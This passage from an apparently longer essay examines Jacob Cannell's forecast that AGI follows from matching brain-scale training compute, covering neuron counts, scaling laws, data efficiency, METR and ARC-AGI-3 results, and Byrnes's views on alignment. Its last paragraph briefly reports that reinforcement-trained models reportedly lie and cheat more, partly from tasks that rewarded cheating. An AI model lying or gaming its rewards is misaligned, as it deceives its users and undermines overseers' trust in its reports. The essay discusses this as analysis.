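| Ethereum mining (2018–2022) | 5 × 10²⁸ | None |

The last row shows why the conditions matter. The computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum performed thousands of times more computation than a human brain does in 30 years, but they had no model to train and no data to learn from.

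Cannell then extended the trend in the training compute of large AI systems. It implied AI about as capable as a honey bee between 2012 and 2016, as a raven between 2016 and 2024, and as a human between 2026 and 2032. He gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. He thought money would not be the obstacle, because Nvidia's next GPU could supply 10²⁵ operations in under 1,000 GPU-years, for a few tens of millions of dollars. At the chip's peak speed of 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, that would take about 88 GPU-years, so his estimate allowed for chips running well below their peak.

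Cannell forecast that many groups would train AI at the brain's level of compute and that one of them would find a design that worked. He gave any single project at that scale only a small chance of success. He did not expect AGI to come from simply enlarging existing models, and he conceded that it might need new algorithms. He considered three things that might keep his forecast from coming true: chips could stop improving, companies could decide that fully general AI was too risky to sell, or the human brain could turn out to have some special ingredient.

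### Are humans just scaled-up primates?

Cannell responds to the last worry by arguing that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain with more neurons and a longer childhood. Early humans evolved over about a million years, which he thinks is too short for evolution to invent a new architecture, and other mammals have the same main brain parts. On his account, rising P took our ancestors past a threshold where they could reliably pass on inventions. From then on, each generation learned from a compressed record of its ancestors' experience as well as from its own. This feedback, which he compares to a nuclear chain reaction, favoured still larger brains and longer childhoods.

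Hanson holds a similar view. According to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he thinks language and cultural evolution came from several modest brain improvements. He also said that evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates would influence his view.

The best evidence that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counts neurons. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) examined one adult male African elephant and found 257 billion neurons, three times the human average. (Cannell gives 2.6 billion, which must be a slip, since he also calls it three times the human number.) But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, possibly to handle signals from the trunk. The cortex had only 5.6 billion, against about 16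 billion in humans. The group had earlier proposed that the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum tracks cognitive ability best. The elephant is a clear counterexample to that proposal, but is consistent with a version that counts only neurons in the cortex.

Cannell's formula counts synapses, however, and larger neurons have room for more of them. The same study estimates that elephant cortical neurons, including their branches, are 10 to 40 times larger than those of other mammals. If each had only three times as many synapses as a human neuron, the elephant's cortex would have as many synapses as ours, and Cannell would need another explanation for the difference in ability.

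Cannell already needs an explanation other than P for the long-finned pilot whale. By his figures, it has 37 billion cortical neurons to a human's 15 billion and matures about 50% faster. Even if that halves its training time, its P is about 1.2 times a human's, assuming equal numbers of synapses per neuron. That margin is too small to trust, since *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages for the human cortex range from 10.2 to 21 billion neurons. Still, a whale with roughly human P should be roughly as intelligent as a human. Cannell replies that the open ocean offers less to learn from and few chances to use tools. That may well be true, but then the difference in intelligence comes from the environment rather than from P.

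Cannell's prediction about parrots did better, at least at first. A critic asked why parrots outdo cats at language despite having much smaller brains, and suggested that parrots had evolved circuits for such tasks. Cannell offered to bet that parrots have more neurons in the regions equivalent to cortex than cats have in their cortex. He cited research that found as many neurons in those regions in the largest parrots and ravens as in the cortex of many monkeys. Cats have fewer cortical neurons than those monkeys.

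The critic then turned to chimpanzees, which have about six billion cortical neurons but seem to do worse at language than Alex, a parrot that had learned about 100 words by age 29. Cannell, who guessed that parrots have one to three billion equivalent neurons, answered that parrots keep learning for an unusually long time and that researchers had tested too few chimpanzees. But chimpanzees also grow up slowly, and the critic's explanation looks simpler.

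Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, asked when universal learners were supposed to have evolved. A bumblebee, with its million neurons, is presumably not one and a human is, so he wanted to know where the threshold lies. Cannell answered that there isn't one. He said that the basic vertebrate brain layout is at least 500 million years old, and that learning gradually takes over from evolution as brains grow and lives lengthen. This answer is coherent, but it undermines the lower rows of his table. If evolution supplied most of what a bee can do, then P, which covers only the bee's lifetime, leaves out most of the work that produced its abilities. Cannell concedes this for the smallest brains.

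### How much the fit proves

Cannell thought his formula fitted the record very well for something so simple. He chose his examples "semi-randomly", by their importance and before calculating anything, and wrote that hundreds more would show the same pattern, though he did not add them. His six animals fall in a sensible order whether ranked by the formula, by number of synapses alone, or by time to maturity alone, so their order doesn't show that multiplying the two quantities is right.

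The other side of the comparison, intelligence, has no measurements. Cannell imagined a committee of experts ranking animals and AI systems by intelligence, but when his readers tried it, they disagreed. One thought Gato, a DeepMind system that played games, chatted and controlled a robot arm, was less capable than a typical lizard. Cannell put it closer to a raven, and the two animals are 2,000 times apart in his table.

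VPT caused similar trouble. Cannell at first wrote that it played Minecraft as well as trained humans, but withdrew the claim after an organiser of a Minecraft AI competition objected. The organiser also rated VPT well below a cat, although VPT's training compute exceeds a raven's.

Comparisons between systems that do the same job are better evidence. Training CLIP, an OpenAI vision model, took about 10²¹ operations, the same as Cannell's estimate for the visual cortex of an owl monkey. He ranks CLIP's vision between the monkey's and ours. The number of operations used to train GPT-3 is within a factor of about three of his estimate for the human language areas. He also cites brain-imaging studies that found similar features in language models and in those areas. We would expect this if brains and networks learn in similar ways. However, each match covers a narrow skill, and the amounts of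 experience differ greatly. By Cannell's count, a person takes in about 3 billion words by the age of 30, while GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

Nobody knows the brain's computing power to within a factor of three, either. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He finds it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (basic arithmetic operations per second) would be enough to match the brain's performance, and thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough. Over Cannell's 10⁹ seconds, that range becomes 10²² to 10²⁶ operations. Cannell's figure of 10²⁵ is within the range, but GPT-3's training compute is well above the lower end. If the largest training runs grew tenfold every two years, the range alone would spread the date of brain parity over eight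 years.

Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to run a system as capable as a brain, and he warns that training one takes much more. To estimate training, Cannell assumes that an artificial network can learn in about as many cycles as a person lives through. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra did not assume this. She started from estimates like Carlsmith's and modeled how much training artificial networks of that size would need. Cannell cites her results as 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, depending on how much experience each learning step takes. He objected that the same method would have put monkey-level vision far in the future, when networks already had it. A reader replied that less cautious inputs would bring Cotra's date into the 2020s too. The gap between 10²⁵ and 10³⁶ still shows how much the forecast depends on Cannell's assumption about learning speed.

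### Does the forecast need an efficient brain?

Cannell had another reason to think he had not greatly underestimated the brain's computing power. In a separate essay in 2022, he argued that the brain's energy efficiency is close to the physical limit, so its 10 watts cannot power much more computation than he had counted.

Readers disputed several steps. For example, Cannell argued that the need for cooling helps explain why the brain isn't smaller, and calculated that a brain a tenth as wide would reach about 1,180 kelvin. His formula applies to an object that loses heat only by radiation, but blood carries heat out of the brain. He replied that he had meant the temperature without active cooling, and that this part was not central to his case.

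The forecast doesn't depend on most of this. If GPUs use 100 times as much electricity as a brain for the same work, AGI becomes more expensive to train but takes no more operations. The forecast does need an upper limit on the brain's computing, and physics provides only a high one. Carlsmith, who uses the physical limits as an upper bound, thinks there is a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 100,000 times Cannell's figure. Cannell also inferred from the brain's efficiency that AGI will have to resemble the brain, but Byrnes asks why a very different algorithm couldn't approach the same limits.

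### Do ideas follow hardware?

Cannell and Byrnes agree that an AGI would probably be affordable on 2022 chips if anyone knew how to build it. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes quotes Cannell as saying that "we are limited by algorithmic knowledge". Cannell still uses hardware to forecast when AGI will arrive because he thinks the algorithms will follow: "Ideas are cheap, hardware is not." Researchers often have to train a large network to find out whether an idea works, which he compares to writing software in a world where compiling a program takes months. Once many groups can afford to train at the brain's scale, he expects them to test enough ideas to find the right ones.

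Byrnes doubts that ideas arrive so quickly. His example is belief propagation, a method for working out probabilities in a network of connected facts, which Judea Pearl published in 1982. Byrnes wonders why nobody had published it in 1962, or even 1922, though he allows there may be a good answer. He would not be surprised if 10 or 20 years passed between many groups having enough compute for AGI and someone building it. In 2022 he guessed that finding the algorithms would take 5 to 30 years, and getting them working another 5 to 10.

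The history of deep learning gives Cannell some support. AlexNet transformed image recognition in 2012 mostly by running an existing kind of network on faster chips. But because the idea already existed, AlexNet shows only that a lack of hardware can delay a good idea, not that people find good ideas once the hardware exists. Byrnes suspects that he and Cannell are imagining different discoveries, with Cannell expecting small adjustments to current methods and Byrnes expecting something bigger. Training compute is a reasonable way to forecast when AGI will arrive if only small adjustments are missing, but matching the brain's compute is a poor guide to when someone will find an idea as new as belief propagation was in 1982.

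## Has the success of large AI models confirmed the thesis?

By December 2023, Cannell thought large AI models had confirmed his thesis. In the comments on Thane Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), he wrote that AI systems had begun to match people once they trained with a similar amount of computation. He called this the "greatest validation" of the scaling hypothesis, and therefore of his 2015 essay. According to that hypothesis, a sufficiently general learning system gains new abilities mainly through more compute, data and size. Cannell rated OpenAI's language model GPT-4 at least as capable as the brain's language areas alone, though weak at planning, creativity and movement. He also thought its success helped to rule out evolved modularity.

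*A Decade Later* (2025), by the staff of Cannell's company, Vast, says that AI progress has validated the idea that learning is the key to building intelligent systems. That claim is narrower than Cannell's and easier to defend, because it is about how to build AI and leaves open how the brain works.

### From machines back to brains

The inference from AI to the brain can fail in two ways. Artificial networks might keep improving with scale by a method that no brain uses, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Or the cortex might be a general learner whose algorithm nobody has discovered, in which case Cannell could have been right about the brain even if GPT-4 had performed poorly.

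Large language models (LLMs) also train mostly on text that people wrote. If people have innate machinery for grammar or for reading each other's intentions, that text reflects its effects, and a network can learn those effects without having the machinery. Cannell would expect GPT-4 to have good grammar, but Cosmides and Tooby could also expect it for this reason.

The models do refute the claim that such abilities have to be innate. Duchaine, Cosmides and Tooby argued that a learner without built-in assumptions about each subject would face too many possible explanations of its experience. The transformer, the type of network behind the GPT models, has very few such assumptions. Engineers developed it for language, but networks with almost the same design then learned to recognise images, play games and process audio. A simple architecture can therefore learn complex abilities, at least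 when it has an enormous amount of data.

In a 2023 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Quintin Pope used the transformer in this way and cited Cannell's essay. Yudkowsky had said on a podcast that humans are not fully general, because otherwise they would be as good at coding as at throwing or running. Pope answered that evolution gave people a learning process biased towards skills their ancestors needed, but not the skills themselves. He also cited people who learn to use a substitute sense, but this is weaker support.

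Pope also thinks LLMs resemble the brain in learning mostly by predicting their data and only a little from rewards. The engineers were not trying to copy the brain, so he concluded that they and evolution had converged on similar solutions. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired computing, agrees that engineers made many recent advances without following biology, but stresses how much the results differ from brains. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes points out that artificial neurons and adjustable connections came from neuroscience, so that part of the resemblance is not a coincidence. He gives more weight to ideas that AI researchers invented and only later recognised in the brain, which arguably include learning by prediction.

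Cannell also says he predicted the shape of transformers in 2015, two years before they existed. He may mean the N² gates in his model of the basal ganglia. A transformer similarly calculates a weight for every pair of positions in a text, which sets how much information passes between them. The likeness is loose, because his gates connected brain modules and a separate structure had to learn to control them.

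### What does a bigger network learn?

The best-known statement of the scaling hypothesis is Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). It credits the idea to the pioneers of artificial neural networks and to later deep learning researchers, and credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with forecasting when the hardware would arrive. Cannell also admires Moravec, but he argued from the brain to AI, whereas Gwern started from the behaviour of GPT-3. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters (adjustable connection strengths) as its predecessor and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which nobody had designed it to do.

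Gwern's explanation is that large networks contain a huge number of smaller possible models, and that training favours the simplest one that predicts the data. When a network has only a few sums to learn, the simplest solution is to memorise the answers. As the number of sums grows, the list of answers gets longer while the rule for addition stays the same length, so the rule eventually becomes the simpler solution and the network switches to it.

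Ruthenis raised the same issue when he asked Cannell what a universal learning machine learns, and suggested "Look-up tables?" Cannell answered that most people do learn addition partly as a table, for single digits, together with a short mental procedure for longer numbers. Ruthenis accepts that the brain's learning algorithms are simple and that the genome specifies little else. His broader objection is that the algorithms a system learns depend on its combination of architecture, scale and data, and that only some combinations can produce general intelligence, while more scale does not help the others. In his extreme example, a system that throws away its input and spends 10²⁵ operations generating random numbers learns nothing.

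Cannell replied that suitable architectures are neither rare nor complicated. Primates, whales, elephants and some birds all evolved capable brains, and octopuses became quite intelligent with a very different anatomy. He sees no architectural advance worth mentioning in the human brain. A reader objected that mice had become better at some learning tasks after researchers gave them human glial cells, which support neurons. Cannell admitted that he would not have predicted this, though he suspected that the change made the mice use more energy.

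Much of their disagreement comes from how "universal learning machine" is defined. If such a machine can by definition learn anything at sufficient scale, then scaling one up must eventually produce general intelligence. Ruthenis's question is then whether a transformer is a universal learning machine, which can't be determined from the definition or the neuroscience. Cannell himself said that transformers lacked true recurrence (feeding their internal results back in as input) and that GPT-4 lacked components for planning. He expected engineers to fix these problems soon and thought most of the fixes would only make the systems more efficient.

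### The forecast so far

The computing power arrived earlier than Cannell expected. His trend put human-level AI between 2026 and 2032, at about 10²⁵ training operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly 70 times as much as GPT-3. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

GPT-4 was not AGI, but Cannell had never said that compute would be enough without the right design. Most groups that reached this scale trained variants of the transformer, so they tested far fewer designs than the number of models suggests.

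Later systems have overcome much of what held GPT-4 back. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. That length was about an hour in March 2025. METR (November 2026) reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, compared with every seven months in its earlier research.

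Models have also improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules players must work out for themselves. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these November results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

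METR's results in particular favour Cannell over Ruthenis on how far LLMs could go. In 2023 Ruthenis expected that turning LLMs into capable agents by having them reason in text would take a prohibitive amount of computation, and he cited the failures of AutoGPT, an early agent. But he added that he wouldn't be "totally flabbergasted" if some clever version worked.

The results give less support to Cannell's formula, P = CT, which predicts ability from training compute. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by 30 points entirely because of the setup around the model, which is the same in both cases. P also leaves out the gains from letting a model reason at length before answering, because that uses computation after training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reports in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that OpenAI's o3 used about 16 million tokens on each task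 in one of METR's test suites.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from rewards, counts towards P, but the model learns much less from each operation. A model that learns by predicting text gets a correction at every token. The Initiative estimates that a model rewarded at the end of a very long chain of reasoning gains less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. P combines both kinds of training into one total, so it doesn't show this difference.

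A small amount of information can still matter a great deal. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, gives an invented example of a model asked for a difficult proof. Its chance of success is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after learning to predict text, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The first step supplies about 156 bits of information and the other two together about 8, but those 8 bits make a nearly useless model useful.

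Architecture also matters. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes cites a 2020 study in which transformers and an older type of network improved with compute along different curves. Because AI companies have been changing architecture, training methods and scale together, the record supports Cannell's general bet on learning and compute better than it supports his claim that ability is roughly proportional to P.

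### A great many more words

V_V complained in 2015 that neural networks need far more data than people do, and this is still true. Someone who hears or reads an average of 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day takes in about 210 million words by the age of 18. At two tokens a word, that is 420 million tokens. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is about 24,000 times that amount, and 100 trillion is about 240,000 times.

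The gap is larger than Cannell's figures implied. His estimate of 3 billion words for a person by the age of 30 works out to about 17,000 words per waking hour. Nonstop conversation at 200 words a minute, which Olin-Ammentorp gives as a typical speed, would come to only 12,000 an hour.

One possible explanation is size. By Cannell's count a human brain has 200 trillion synapses, far more than the number of parameters in GPT-3, and larger networks learn more from each example. But the formula DeepMind researchers published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, implies that size can explain only a little of the gap. For a network with N parameters trained on D tokens, the prediction error is:

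error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. When compute is split optimally between network size and data, the second term is about 0.82 times the third. Making the network infinitely large removes the second term, so the third can grow by a factor of 1.82 before the error returns to its original level. The network then needs about 8.5 times less data, since 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5. That would reduce a 24,000-fold gap to about 2,800-fold. However, the formula describes transformers, and a different kind of learner might follow another curve.

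Another explanation is that children learn from sight, hearing and touch as well as words, and this raw sensory data may match or exceed what the largest models train on. But in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern observes that deaf or blind people often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems), which would be impossible if the volume of sensory data were essential. Gwern also considers whether children learn faster because they choose what to explore, but finds their choices unimpressive.

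V_V concluded that people have stronger priors than networks. Cannell replied that comparisons on Atari games were unfair because human players arrive with trained vision and motor skills. A 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues supports Cannell. They disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could not recognize ladders or monsters, and the time players took to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. Prior knowledge clearly helps a lot, but the experiment cannot show how much of it is innate.

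Cannell's reply works less well for LLMs, which have already learned about almost everything when they start on a new skill. They can often follow a few examples within a conversation, but training a lasting new skill into the network still seems to take far more examples than a person needs. V_V was right about how much data networks need, but his inference that people have strong *innate* priors remains unproven, because a better learning algorithm could also explain the gap.

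### Robots, and learning on the job

Brains keep learning while performing tasks. Olin-Ammentorp notes, in work revised in February 2026, that people can use new information immediately and also retain it, while the long-term learning of current AI systems is limited. A model's parameters do not normally change when it solves a problem.

Companies could train a model on the work it has done. Byrnes doubts this would achieve much, because the model would also learn its own mistakes, become more confident in them and make further mistakes. This danger is serious where nobody checks the work, but less so where tests or experiments can reveal errors. METR's results also show how much a model can accomplish before it needs any lasting memory.

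Robotics is harder to reconcile with Cannell's formula. Olin-Ammentorp still lists natural environments as difficult for AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points out that a person can learn to pilot an unfamiliar robot within hours, without anyone running a research project first. In 2023 Cannell said that general robotics is harder than language or early AGI. Yet in his own table, a lizard achieves general control of its body with 10¹⁹ operations, two million times fewer than GPT-4's training run. He could fairly answer that text contains very little data about moving a body, but then the type of data would explain the difference, rather than P.

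### Byrnes's other paradigm

Byrnes agrees with Cannell that the cortex is a general learner, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about today's AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that the cortex runs a simple, powerful learning algorithm that nobody has discovered. Dozens of contradictory theories describe what the cortex's layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, he says, researchers could turn it into a program that sees, talks, invents sciences and runs companies, but the existing simulations are toys.

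He guesses that an AI based on this algorithm could train from scratch on something like a single gaming GPU, which would mean researchers have had enough compute for years. He also guesses that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research. He expects AGI in "probably 5–25 years" and thinks LLMs will never reach superintelligence.

Byrnes argues that even a discovery this valuable can take a long time, in reply to the obvious objection that someone should have made it by now. He points out that people were slow to put wheels on suitcases, and that when he was writing in mid-2025, mathematicians had still not proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, perhaps because even an elegant proof can be hard to find. In November 2026 someone proved it with the help of AI. The long wait fits his argument, but AI's role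 weakens his prediction that LLMs would help find the new paradigm only in the way that search engines and software libraries do. If AI can help find a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859, it might also help find a learning algorithm.

The cortex is good evidence that more data-efficient learning is possible, though some of its efficiency may come from evolution. Byrnes's figures for hardware and research time are much more speculative. By early 2026 he had stopped predicting that LLMs would plateau, and acknowledged that their abilities would probably have surprised him if he had made a firm forecast. He still expects them to struggle as tasks become less like anything in their training data.

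### Would AI minds resemble ours?

Cannell expects AI minds to be recognisably human because their learning algorithms resemble the brain's and because they train on human thoughts. In his exchange with Ruthenis, he said that an AGI very similar to an uploaded human mind would need to be only about as well aligned as people are. This did not reassure Ruthenis, who pointed to the history of religious and colonial violence, in which people with the same kind of brain killed each other because their values differed.

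In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes accepts that practical AGI will probably use learning algorithms like the brain's, but says that people often confuse a learning algorithm with the trained model it produces. He thinks one brain-like algorithm trained with 1,000 different reward functions could produce 1,000 very different sets of goals. The systems might behave alike for a while, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with money, allies and information.

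On this view, LLMs seem human because of their data. Training on text in which a person wrote a certain word makes an LLM more likely to write that word in a similar context. Byrnes says human imitation instead depends on what the observer already wants. Someone may want to try skateboarding after seeing an admired friend do it, but not after seeing an enemy do it. A brain-like AI that watched people would learn a great deal about their values without adopting any of them, unless its designers gave it something like human social instincts, which nobody yet knows how to write as code.

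If Byrnes is right, an AI that learned more like a brain could be less human than GPT-4. His argument also applies to LLMs as companies rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards success whether or not a person would have done the task that way. He cites reports from heavy users that models trained this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones. Faulty training tasks that rewarded cheating may explain some of this. He thinks companies can fix those tasks, but he does not know whether they can eliminate the problem.
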